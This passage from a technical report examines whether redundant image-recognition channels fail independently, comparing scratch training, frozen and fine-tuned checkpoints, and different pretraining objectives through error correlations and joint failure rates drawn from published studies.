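The researchers also compared the networks' internal features with centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks scored between 0.12 and 0.43, depending on the layer. Two scratch networks scored below 0.01 at every layer, but their errors were about as correlated as those of the fine-tuned pair, so showing that two channels compute different features does not show that they fail on different inputs.

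Results were better on chest X-rays. The networks detected five conditions, and training from scratch lowered accuracy by only 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The mixed pair had fewer joint failures than two fine-tuned networks on four conditions and more on the fifth. The total across all five fell from 25,183 to 23,688, or about 6%.

That is a modest reduction in the quantity that matters. It comes from one pair of networks of each kind, so a difference of a few percent could be due to chance. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and its mistakes could hide a larger benefit. Together, the results on the two tasks suggest that a channel trained from scratch can help when it is nearly as accurate as the pretrained channel it replaces.

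### Giving each channel its own training data

If shared task data are a common cause, the next step is to give each channel its own data. Gottschalk and colleagues tried this with small convolutional networks trained from scratch, either to read handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset or to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. For each pair of networks, they varied whether the two shared training data, an architecture and a method for drawing the initial weights. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

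Changing the architecture or the initialiser barely affected the correlation. The architectural change only added a third convolutional layer to the usual two, so the result is weak evidence about very different designs. Using separate training data had a clear effect, as the table shows for pairs that shared everything else. The joint failure rates are calculated with the formula for two channels with equal error rates.

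| Task | Training data | ρ | Average accuracy | Both wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Shared | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| EMNIST | Separate | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |

The lower correlation did not improve safety. On EMNIST, the loss of accuracy cancelled out the benefit, and on CIFAR-10, the pair trained on separate data failed together more often. Reporting only ρ would have made both changes look like improvements.

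The fall in accuracy is puzzling. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half of the data so that pairs with shared data would have no advantage. Average accuracy should therefore have been about the same whether or not a pair shared data. If it had been, and ρ had still fallen as measured, the joint failure rate would have dropped to about 5.4% on EMNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10. Separate data might thus reduce joint failures by between a twentieth and a sixth if each channel can have its own full-sized dataset.

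The researchers also sorted the test images by how uncertain the two networks were and measured ρ within eight equal-sized groups. Even for pairs that differed in data, architecture and initialiser, errors on the most confidently classified EMNIST images were almost perfectly correlated, while ρ was 0.27 in the most uncertain group. The correlation among confident errors is discouraging because a system cannot use low confidence as a warning when both channels are confidently wrong. Some of these images may be mislabelled.

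Finally, they tried to remove the correlation during training by adding a penalty whenever one network gave a high probability to a wrong answer that the other had chosen. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Committees of up to five networks still performed far worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) offers a theory that helps explain why new random weights achieve so little. It distinguishes errors caused by the randomness of training from errors caused by an unrepresentative dataset. Retraining with new randomness can correct an error if other runs on the same data would have got the input right. If the data contain no evidence about an input, nearly every run will fail on it, and only more data can help.

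Two channels can share an error when a rare group happens to be missing from their training data. Suppose that wheelchair users appear in one of every 10,000 street images, and that a detector recognises them only if its training data include at least one. If both channels train on the same 10,000 images, there is about a 37% chance that the set contains no wheelchair users and neither channel recognises them. If each channel has its own 10,000 images, the chance that both sets lack wheelchair users is about 14%.

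But training both channels on all 20,000 images also leaves a 14% chance of missing the group. Pooling lets a single example reach both channels, when it might reach only one if the data were kept separate. For this kind of blind spot, the benefit comes from adding images rather than from keeping them apart. Reducing the risk to 1% would take about 46,000 images in total.

Splitting the dataset can still have some value. Cohen and colleagues point to a result in which two models trained on separate halves of a dataset have a lower guaranteed joint error, averaged over all inputs, than one model trained on the whole. The advantage grows only logarithmically with dataset size, and the result assumes that some model of the chosen type would make no errors, which is not true of real perception tasks.

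### The cost in accuracy and labelled data

The accuracy of the scratch channel is therefore decisive, and it depends mainly on how much task data the team has. The classic measurements are in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018), which compares the same object detector trained on COCO with and without ImageNet pretraining. COCO is a set of everyday photographs with boxes drawn around objects from 80 categories. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, places boxes more accurately and makes fewer false detections.

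| COCO training images | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

The scratch detector caught up when trained on 10,000 images or more, but was far behind with 3,500. With 1,000, it reached only 5.4 even after the researchers tuned its training settings. A scratch detector therefore needs a minimum number of images, which for COCO was between 3,500 and 10,000.

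The scratch detector also needed longer training to catch up. On the full dataset, it scored 36.8 after 180,000 training steps, when the pretrained one had already reached 40.3, and it took about 540,000 steps to match the pretrained detector. He and colleagues argue that engineers had underrated training from scratch because they used short schedules. They also had to replace the standard normalisation method, which keeps the signals inside a network on a stable scale, because it works poorly with the small batches that detectors use. Pretrained detectors avoid this problem by reusing statistics from pretraining.

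The number of images is only a rough guide to whether a dataset is large enough. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark with about 15,000 training images, the scratch detector scored 77.6 and the pretrained one 82.7 on the benchmark's own metric. He et al. suspect that the scratch detector did worse because VOC has fewer labelled objects, 2.3 per image compared with about seven in COCO. Driving data raise a similar problem because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. Gottschalk et al. assume that frames become roughly independent only after the car has moved about ten metres.

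They estimate that labelling one frame takes 5 to 90 minutes, which costs about €0.78 to €22.50 at 2019 German wages. Labelling 10,000 images would then cost between €8,000 and €225,000, and a set as large as COCO between €92,000 and €2.7 million. Using fully separate data for two channels would double these costs. A carmaker could afford this, but the budget has to cover rare conditions as well as ordinary streets.

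The COCO results are eight years old and compare scratch training only with ImageNet pretraining. They do not show whether a scratch detector can match one built on a recent backbone trained on far more images, or how it would perform under distribution shift. Pretrained detectors are fragile under such shift. In *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025), the strongest of a family of ImageNet-pretrained detectors scored 0.249 on familiar thermal images and 0.122 on unfamiliar ones. A scratch channel would have to be compared with its pretrained partner on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

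Recent comparisons mostly use small, specialised image collections rather than driving data, and they agree that pretraining matters a great deal when data are scarce. *Rethinking Pretraining for Specialized Design Data* (2026) reports that ImageNet pretraining added 18 to 22 percentage points of accuracy on a small set of cultural designs. Training on many different crops of each image reduced that gain to between 3 and 7 points. Better use of the available images can therefore recover much, but not all, of the accuracy lost by training from scratch.

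*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reports a larger gap, with a small network trained from scratch scoring 70.8% and a pretrained one 90.2%. Each class contained only five to ten distinct objects. The two networks had different architectures and the scores come from single runs, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020), Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues worked with 1,000 images per task. They ruled out training from scratch because they considered pretrained weights necessary for competitive accuracy, and they ruled out splitting the data because they considered the datasets too small.

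To avoid a public checkpoint, a team could also pretrain its own backbone on images close to the task. The evidence for this approach is mixed. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks pretrained on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of wildlife photographs much closer to the test images. The ImageNet networks were more accurate, and pretraining on both collections did not improve accuracy over ImageNet alone.

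Automatic labelling can make a large private training set affordable. In *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026), detectors trained on 50 hand-labelled images performed poorly. Training them first on automatically labelled images raised their scores by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a redundant channel, the team would need to check where the labelling software came from. If it runs on the other channel's checkpoint, it may fail to label the pedestrians that channel misses, and the scratch channel will learn to ignore them too.

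## Freezing or fine-tuning a shared checkpoint

When task data are too scarce to train a channel from scratch, both teams may have to start from the same checkpoint. They can still choose how much of it to change. Linear probing keeps the backbone's weights fixed, while full fine-tuning can change all of them.

### What each option can change

Two probed channels have separate output layers but use the same features. If the backbone gives a crouching child and a litter bin identical features, neither channel can detect the child without raising a false alarm for the bin.

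Real features are rarely identical. When they differ only slightly, an output layer needs large weights to exploit the difference, and learning those weights reliably takes many labelled examples.

The two output layers also tend to end up alike. With fixed features, the usual training loss is convex, so two layers trained for long enough on the same images give nearly the same answers on similar images, whatever their initial weights.

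Full fine-tuning removes the hard limit because each team's training can alter the features, but the weights usually don't move far. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the weights of their ResNet-50 networks. After training on clip art, two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet checkpoint were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the two distances were much closer, at 200 and 255.

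These distances are a rough guide at best, since reordering a network's neurons changes its weights without changing its output. Feature similarity is a more direct measure, and on the X-rays it fell from 0.82 after the first block of layers to 0.16 after the last for two fine-tuned networks. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the later layers most and left much of the early processing in common, although similarity did not decline steadily in the clip-art networks.

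### The pre-train basin

Neyshabur and colleagues also blended the weights of two trained networks, θ₁ and θ₂, and measured the accuracy of the resulting networks on test images. Each blend had weights (1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ between 0 and 1. Accuracy dropped sharply for blends of two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. There was no such drop when both networks had been fine-tuned from one checkpoint, and some blends did slightly better than either original network.

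A basin is a region of weights with low error throughout. Neyshabur and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint share a basin even when one is trained on photographs and the other on drawings. Two detectors fine-tuned from one checkpoint by teams that film different streets would therefore probably share a basin too.

Two networks in the same basin can still make different mistakes. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) tried to build groups of diverse networks within one basin. Without information from other basins, these groups performed clearly worse than groups of independently trained networks. Training the members to imitate networks from other basins almost closed the gap for convolutional networks. Diverse solutions therefore exist within a basin, but finding them this way requires the independent networks that a team was trying to avoid training.

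Networks in separate loss basins can still make similar mistakes. The clip-art networks trained from scratch had errors about as correlated as those of the fine-tuned ones. A better test of the effect of sharing a checkpoint compares equally accurate networks that start from different pretrained weights.

### One checkpoint against five

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with ResNet-50 in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*. They used five checkpoints pretrained in the same way on ImageNet from different random initializations. They compared an ensemble of five networks all fine-tuned from one checkpoint with an ensemble of five networks each fine-tuned from a different checkpoint. Each ensemble averaged its networks' predictions. They ran the experiment with both supervised and self-supervised checkpoints. CIFAR-100 contains tiny photographs in 100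 classes, and SUN-397 contains 397 types of scene.

| Pretraining | Task | Ensemble accuracy, one checkpoint | Ensemble accuracy, five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.69% |
| Supervised | CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.82% |
| Supervised | SUN-397 | 62.23% | 64.65% |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 98.14% |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 88.10% |
| Self-supervised | SUN-397 | 65.77% | 67.04% |

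Ensembles fine-tuned from separate checkpoints were more accurate than those fine-tuned from one shared checkpoint in every comparison, in line with earlier results by Mustafa and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 with supervised pretraining, a single fine-tuned network averaged 84.5% accuracy. Ensembling added 1.2 points with one checkpoint and 2.4 points with five.

Ensemble gain is only indirect evidence that errors have become less correlated, because it doesn't measure how often two channels would fail together. An average of five outputs can be right when several of them are wrong, and it can improve simply because averaging dampens overconfident answers.

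The researchers also measured how often paired networks disagreed, which is more informative. They divided the share of images on which two networks gave different answers by the larger of the two error rates, and multiplied by 100. On CIFAR-100, pairs from the same supervised checkpoint scored 60 and pairs from separate checkpoints scored 83. With self-supervised checkpoints, the scores were 66 and 80.

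These scores set a lower limit on joint failures. Suppose two networks have the same error rate p and give different answers on a share d of the images. Their answers differ whenever exactly one of them is right, so this happens on at most a share d of the images, and the joint failure rate is at least p − d/2. For the supervised networks, a second network from the same checkpoint therefore repeats at least 70% of the first one's errors, while a network from a separate checkpoint repeats at least 59%. The corresponding lower limits on ρ are about 0.64 and 0.51. The true values are higher if the networks gave two different wrong answers on some images, so the benefit of separate checkpoints could be somewhat larger or smaller than these limits suggest. Errors remained strongly correlated even without shared weights.

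The advantage of separate checkpoints persisted under distribution shift. On copies of the test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the networks were wrong on about 43% of images. The second network repeated at least 71% of the first one's errors when they shared a checkpoint, and at least 60% when they used separate ones.

A team with only one checkpoint might try to force its network out of the basin. Sadrtdinov and colleagues did this by repeatedly raising the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and then lowering it before saving a network. With high rates and long cycles, the networks became about as diverse as those from separate checkpoints, but they lost much of the benefit of pretraining. With self-supervised pretraining, the individual networks' average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 86.0% to 82.5%. The accuracy of the ensemble of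 five fell to 85.6%, below that of a single network fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

Milder methods helped without leaving the basin. The most successful one fine-tunes one network normally, then starts each of the others from that finished network with a higher learning rate. This closed about 40% to 80% of the gap to separate checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, with almost no loss of individual accuracy. But on corrupted images, these ensembles did worse than ordinary fine-tuned ones. A carmaker using the method would also have to give one team's finished detector to the other, which would undo much of the organisational separation between the teams.

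Two teams would naturally choose different training settings, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tested the effect of such differences. Varying the learning rate, training length and image alterations raised the one-checkpoint ensemble's accuracy on SUN-397 from 65.8% to 66.5% and the five-checkpoint ensemble's from 67.0% to 67.5%, leaving a gap of about one percentage point.

Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) report ρ directly in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, although for language rather than vision. They removed a different 30% of the weights from each copy of BERT, a pretrained language model, before fine-tuning it. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the pruned copies had an error correlation of 0.62 to 0.63, and ordinary fine-tuned copies were less diverse. Pruning did not help on four other tasks because it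 made the individual models less accurate, which cancelled the gain.

### Agreement that stays high while accuracy falls

A comparator works best if the channels disagree more in conditions that make them less accurate. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) found that channels built on one checkpoint may not do this.

The paper builds on a regularity in networks trained from scratch. On many datasets, when each network's accuracy on familiar images is plotted against its accuracy on shifted ones, the points fall near a straight line after a standard rescaling. Agreement between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, falls near the same line, so it can be used to estimate accuracy under shift without any labels.

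The researchers tested whether this holds for models fine-tuned from a single checkpoint. For vision they used linear probing on a version of CLIP, varying one source of randomness at a time:

- **Data order.** Every run used the same training images in a different order.
- **Data subset.** Each run used its own random 10% of the training images.
- **Output layer.** Each run started its output layer from different random weights.

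When runs differed only in data order or data subset, their agreement under shift stayed close to its level on familiar images, even though accuracy fell. With random output layers, agreement fell to the same line as accuracy. Estimates of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by an average of 15% with random output layers, 37% with different data orders and 36% with different subsets.

The models trained on different random tenths of a dataset still agreed too much, even though two such subsets have only about a tenth of their images in common. So giving each of the two detector teams its own task data is not enough to make a comparator reliable when both teams freeze the same backbone.

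Excess agreement makes a comparator miss more failures, as an invented example shows. When two channels are both wrong on a yes-or-no decision, they always agree. If each channel has error rate p and they disagree on a fraction d of images, both are therefore wrong on exactly p − d/2. Suppose each channel is 95% accurate on clear days and the two agree on 94% of images. The comparator flags the 6% where they disagree and misses the 2% where both are wrong. In fog, each channel's accuracy drops to 70%. If agreement drops only to 90%, the comparator flags 10% of images and misses joint failures on 25%. If agreement also drops to 70%, it flags 30% and misses joint failures on 15%, which is still poor but gives the system much more warning that something is wrong.

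Saxena and colleagues offer no theory of why a random output layer helps, and the question is not settled. One plausible reason is that some features barely vary in the training images, so training leaves the output weights on those features near their random starting values. When fog or snow activates such a feature, the two output layers react differently.

Random starting weights take no extra effort, so two teams have little reason to start from the same output layer. But different starting weights cannot help a channel tell a child from a litter bin if the frozen features are identical for the two objects. The extra disagreement between channels could also come from new errors in one of them, so engineers have to check accuracy under distribution shift too.

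The source of randomness mattered less with full fine-tuning, but random output layers still gave the most reliable estimates in 450 fully fine-tuned language models. For questions about Amazon reviews, the average error was 6% with random output layers, 10% with different data orders and 16% with different subsets. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the source matters less as the weights move further from the checkpoint.

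### Whether fine-tuning removes inherited faults

Correlation figures average over all inputs, but a safety engineer also needs to know whether a particular fault in a checkpoint survives in the detectors built on it. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted faults to trace them.

Researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, which taught the network to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the network to other image collections in which the square never appeared. To measure the fault, they added the square to test images that the adapted network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong. The fault carried over to every collection they tried when the backbone was frozen. It also carried over with full fine-tuning, but more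 weakly. Altering a small percentage of the source images was enough to cause this, and altering more had no clear effect on how strongly the fault carried over.

A simplified linear model shows how such a fault can survive. Each training step changes the weights only in directions in which the task images vary, so if the square never appears in the task data, training doesn't change the model's response to it. In a deep network, features overlap, so training that changes one response can also change others. That may be why full fine-tuning weakened the fault even without any relevant examples.

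The result changed when the researchers added the square to the task data, spread evenly over all classes so that it no longer predicted anything. Full fine-tuning then removed the fault. Linear probing could not fully remove it, because the backbone still computed features that responded to the square.

Salman and colleagues also tested ordinary objects, because yellow squares are artificial. They trained a network on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people, then adapted it to pictures of cats and dogs without people. A person in the picture still pushed its answer towards "dog", whether the backbone was frozen or fully fine-tuned.

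The test most relevant to an engineer used an ImageNet network that no one had tampered with. Such networks associate a chain-link pattern with fences and a round yellow shape with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues overlaid these patterns on CIFAR-10 images, which include neither class. Networks adapted from ImageNet reacted to the patterns whether or not the backbone had been frozen, while networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not. Two teams using the same checkpoint could therefore inherit the same sensitivity, even if neither team's data contained an example of it. The researchers did not count joint failures, but a weakness inherited by both teams' networks would be a common cause of failure.

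Later work is more encouraging about correcting inherited bias. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) studied misleading correlations and groups with too few examples in the pretraining data. Fine-tuned models inherited both problems, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with a negligible effect on performance. This agrees with the yellow-square result for full fine-tuning.

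Both repairs depend on knowing about the fault. A team that suspects its detector misses wheelchair users can collect images of them, but it can't collect counterexamples for a weakness no one has noticed, and those weaknesses are the main reason for having a second channel. If only one team corrected the fault, that would still help, because the two detectors would no longer share it.

Pretraining does not always make a fault worse. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), fine-tuned networks relied slightly less on where something appears in the image than networks trained from scratch on the same data did, even though the checkpoint had its own position bias. The task data seem to have contributed more to this weakness than the checkpoint did.

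### What freezing costs in accuracy

If fine-tuning makes errors less alike and faults easier to repair, the reasons to freeze a checkpoint must be accuracy, compute or robustness. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a linear layer on top of frozen features, on ten datasets with a distribution shift. Fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images from the training distribution and linear probing 83%. On shifted images, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

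A small example illustrates their explanation. Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained backbone computes the feature x₁ + x₂, so the output layer only has to multiply it by 2. Although x₂ is always zero in the training data, linear probing learns the weight 2 from x₁, and that weight is also correct when x₂ is nonzero.

Fine-tuning changes the feature and the output weight together. If the output weight starts at zero, gradient descent with very small steps ends with a feature of about 1.6x₁ + x₂ and an output weight of about 1.25. The network's coefficient on x₁ is then correct (1.6 × 1.25 = 2), but its coefficient on x₂ is 1.25 instead of 2. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, because training has changed the backbone in one direction but not in another.

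The example also suggests why random output layers separated the fine-tuned models in the agreement experiments. If the output weight starts at 3 instead of zero, training ends with a response of about 2.9x₂, which is too large rather than too small. Changing the order or choice of training examples does not affect the final response, because x₂ is still zero in all of them.

Fine-tuning did better under shift than freezing the backbone when the pretrained features were weaker or the new images closely resembled the old ones. Training the output layer first with the backbone frozen, then fine-tuning everything, did best overall. It scored 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points higher on shifted ones. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less, so two channels trained this way may stay more alike, though Kumar and colleagues did not measure shared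 errors.

Stronger backbones have since reduced the accuracy lost by freezing. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) froze a self-supervised backbone from Meta with 7 billion weights and trained a detector with 100 million weights on top. The table compares this detector's average precision with that of leading detectors with fine-tuned backbones. COCO-O has the same object categories as COCO but six kinds of distribution shift.

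| Detector | Backbone | COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | Fine-tuned, 0.3 billion weights | 65.4 | 63.7 |
| PEspatial with DETA | Fine-tuned, 1.9 billion weights | 65.3 | 64.0 |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | Frozen, 7 billion weights | 65.6 | 66.4 |

The frozen system matched the other systems on familiar images and beat them by more than two points under distribution shift. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because they use different backbones and DINOv3 is far larger. A backbone of that size would also be hard to run in a car, although Meta provides smaller versions.

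This also differs from linear probing, because the 100 million trainable weights on top let two teams build quite different detectors on the same features. Neither detector can recover anything that the backbone has discarded. Siméoni and colleagues point out that several tasks can share a single run of a frozen backbone, which saves computation. Two redundant channels should not share a run, because one hardware error in it would corrupt both.

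Recent driving studies have found similar results. *The Constant Eye* (2026) compares a frozen and a fine-tuned DINOv3 backbone in a system that plans a car's path. The fine-tuned version scored marginally higher on the standard test, but its score fell substantially when the scenes changed in appearance, while the frozen version's fell only from 86.4 to 84.5. This is the most useful comparison for a carmaker because both versions use the same backbone, though it measures planning rather than detection.

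*FROST-Drive* (2026) reports that a frozen image encoder from a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model outperformed a fully fine-tuned encoder on Waymo driving data. But the fine-tuned encoder outperformed a frozen one pretrained only on ImageNet, so the quality of the pretrained features may explain more of the result than freezing does.

Freezing still reduces accuracy when the images look unlike those used in pretraining. In *DinoDental* (2026), a large DINOv3 model classified one set of dental images with 78.0% accuracy when frozen and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) found that frozen DINOv3 features had no strong advantage over older ImageNet features for finding surface defects. DINOv3 outperformed them only after fine-tuning.

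Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between freezing and full fine-tuning that keeps the pretrained weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to them. On dental X-rays, *DinoDental* reports a score of 95.8 for LoRA with 3 million trainable weights and 95.5 for full fine-tuning with 303 million. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) found LoRA consistently better than full fine-tuning at detecting manipulated photographs, especially when training data were scarce. It suggests that small corrections preserve general features that full fine-tuning can overwrite. However, LoRA could also make two channels less independent, because they keep more of the same backbone. Saxena and colleagues saw similar trends in agreement with LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the difference in independence may be small.

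### Freezing one channel and fine-tuning the other

A carmaker could also freeze the backbone in one channel and fully fine-tune it in the other. The fine-tuned channel would usually be more accurate on ordinary streets, but the frozen one might do better in unfamiliar conditions. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the two methods would have different difficulty functions, which is what a designer wants.

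None of the studies cited here measures the error correlation between a frozen model and a fine-tuned model that share a checkpoint. Bommasani and colleagues found that probing produced more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning, but they used the same method for both models in each comparison. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the features of a checkpoint with those of its fine-tuned copy and found that similarity in the last block of layers was 0.05 on chest X-rays and 0.50 on clip art. However, their results for networks trained from scratch show that low similarity is weak evidence that a pair would fail independently.

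The average accuracies reported by Kumar and colleagues are not enough to determine how often a frozen channel and a fine-tuned one would fail together. Under distribution shift, the frozen models were wrong on 34% of images and the fine-tuned models on 41%. A pair with one of each would fail together on about 14% of images if their errors were independent. If the fine-tuned channel repeated every error of the frozen one, they would fail together on 34%, and the second channel would add nothing.

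The accuracy gap can also make a mixed pair impractical. At the error rates in the dental results, the frozen channel would be wrong on 22% of images and the fine-tuned one on about 8%. Exactly one would be right on at least 13.6% of images, so a comparator would trigger its fallback at least that often. A mixed pair is more promising where a frozen backbone performs nearly as well as a fine-tuned one, as DINOv3 did in the driving planner.

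Measuring the correlation would take much less compute than training a backbone. A team that has already fine-tuned one channel only needs to train an output layer on the original checkpoint and run both channels on the same labelled images. The test should include shifted images, because the two methods are most likely to differ there. It should also include a pair of fine-tuned channels, so the team can compare joint failure rates as well as ρ.

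If the team later discovers a fault in the checkpoint, further fine-tuning on new task data may correct the fine-tuned channel, but the frozen channel will probably need to be unfrozen or given a different checkpoint.

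## Backbones with different pretraining objectives

Two teams with too few images to train from scratch can still avoid a shared checkpoint by starting from different pretrained backbones. Public backbones differ in random starting weights, architecture, pretraining images and pretraining objective, usually in several at once. A team choosing a second backbone needs to know which of these differences make errors less correlated.

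### What each objective rewards

A supervised network assigns a probability to every class in a fixed list. Its loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the correct class, so training favours any feature that helps separate the listed classes. Distinguishing between images of the same class does not lower the loss, so if the label is "bicycle", the network can treat a parked bicycle and one with a rider alike. It may also learn to use the road surface as evidence of a bicycle.

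Contrastive self-supervised training replaces the label with a second view of the same photograph. SimCLR, a well-known method of this kind, makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it. The loss for one copy is

loss = −log [ exp(s(a, a′)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, b)/τ) ]

where a and a′ are the features of the two copies, s measures their similarity and τ is a constant. The sum over b covers a′ and the copies of all the other photographs in the batch. The loss is low when the two copies have similar features and the other photographs do not. The network therefore tends to keep whatever survives the alterations and to drop whatever they change, such as exact colour. If one crop of a street contains a pedestrian at the edge and the other crop does not, the loss favours features that ignore the pedestrian.

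Self-distillation also uses several crops of one photograph, but without comparing it to others. A student network takes one crop and learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network given another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. This training rewards features that stay the same across crops, and matching small crops to large ones teaches the network to relate parts to wholes. DINOv3 uses self-distillation and, according to *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026), adds a step called Gram anchoring, which stabilises the features of individual image patches. Detectors rely on these features to locate objects.

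Masked-image training hides most of a photograph, often 75% of its patches, and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. Layout, edges and texture all help with this. The loss doesn't require the network to give all pedestrians similar features, so an output layer may not separate them well from the background until fine-tuning changes the features. The loss also averages over pixels, so a pedestrian who covers 1% of the hidden area contributes roughly 1% of the terms in the loss.

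Contrastive image-text training uses almost the same formula as SimCLR, with a caption in place of the second augmented copy of the image. The network therefore learns features for things people write about, with little incentive to retain what they leave out. It can match a photograph to the caption "rainy evening in Osaka" without representing the person stepping off the kerb.

These differences suggest that two objectives will produce different blind spots, but also a shared one. Representing a small, dim figure at the edge of the frame does little to improve a model's score on any of the five objectives. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the two channels' difficulty functions would covary positively for such figures, whichever objectives were chosen. Both detectors could still learn to find them from the task data.

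Pretraining objectives are also becoming less distinct. SigLIP 2, a recent image-text backbone from Google, adds captioning, localisation and masked prediction to its image-text loss. If a carmaker pairs it with DINOv3, the two backbones' objectives therefore differ less than the labels "image-text" and "self-supervised" suggest.

### Two checkpoints from the same kind of training

The smallest change is to use a second checkpoint trained in the same way as the first. Mustafa and colleagues measured how much this contributes to ensembles on 19 image-classification tasks, each with 1,000 labelled images. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s pretrained with labels on JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million photographs. An algorithm chose up to 15 fine-tuned networks for each ensemble.

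| What varied among the networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one network) | 70.6% |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | 74.9% |
| Settings in fine-tuning | 75.6% |
| Random starting weights in pretraining | 76.5% |
| Part of JFT used in pretraining | 76.4% |
| Starting weights and part of JFT | 76.8% |
| Starting weights, part of JFT and image alterations in fine-tuning | 77.6% |

Varying the pretraining raised accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, and 0.9 of those 1.2 points came from new random starting weights alone. Most of the overall gain came from natural photographs, where accuracy rose from 80.1% to 82.6%, while on the specialised tasks it rose by only 0.2 points. On versions of ImageNet with a distribution shift, the advantage of varied pretraining grew to 2.2 points.

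These gains are modest, and ensemble accuracy is only indirect evidence about shared errors. Every network learned from labels, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a different objective would add more.

### How errors separate as training methods diverge

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared a much wider range of models, pairing each of 82 image classifiers with the same ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet labels and scored 76.5%. They grouped the classifiers by how their training differed from the ResNet-50's: random initialization, training settings, architecture, objective or dataset. Average error inconsistency (the share of images on which exactly one of the two models is right) rose in that order.

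The table shows some of the pairs, with ρ and the share of repeated errors calculated from the published accuracies and inconsistencies. Zero-shot models, which were not trained on ImageNet labels, compare an image with a written description of each class and choose the closest match. ALIGN, like CLIP, learned to match images to text from the web.

| Model paired with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Accuracy | Exactly one right | ρ | ResNet-50 errors repeated |
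|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained | Random start | 76.2% | 8.5% | 0.76 | 83% |
| ResNet-50, heavy dropout | Training settings | 74.5% | 10.6% | 0.72 | 82% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.9% | 11.4% | 0.68 | 75% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 74.6% | 14.7% | 0.60 | 73% |
| SimCLR, fine-tuned | Objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 0.65 | 75% |
| CLIP-S, trained output layer | Objective and data | 75.7% | 16.9% | 0.54 | 66% |
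| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Objective and data | 76.6% | 21.4% | 0.40 | 54% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0.37 | 53% |

The errors of the most different models are correlated, though less than those of the other pairs, even though Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe them as uncorrelated. If the errors of ResNet-50 and ALIGN were independent, exactly one model would be right on 36.5% of images, rather than the observed 23.0%. Both are wrong on about 12.5%, more than twice the 5.8% expected under independence. A correlation of 0.37 would be far too high for the safety arguments that rely on independence.

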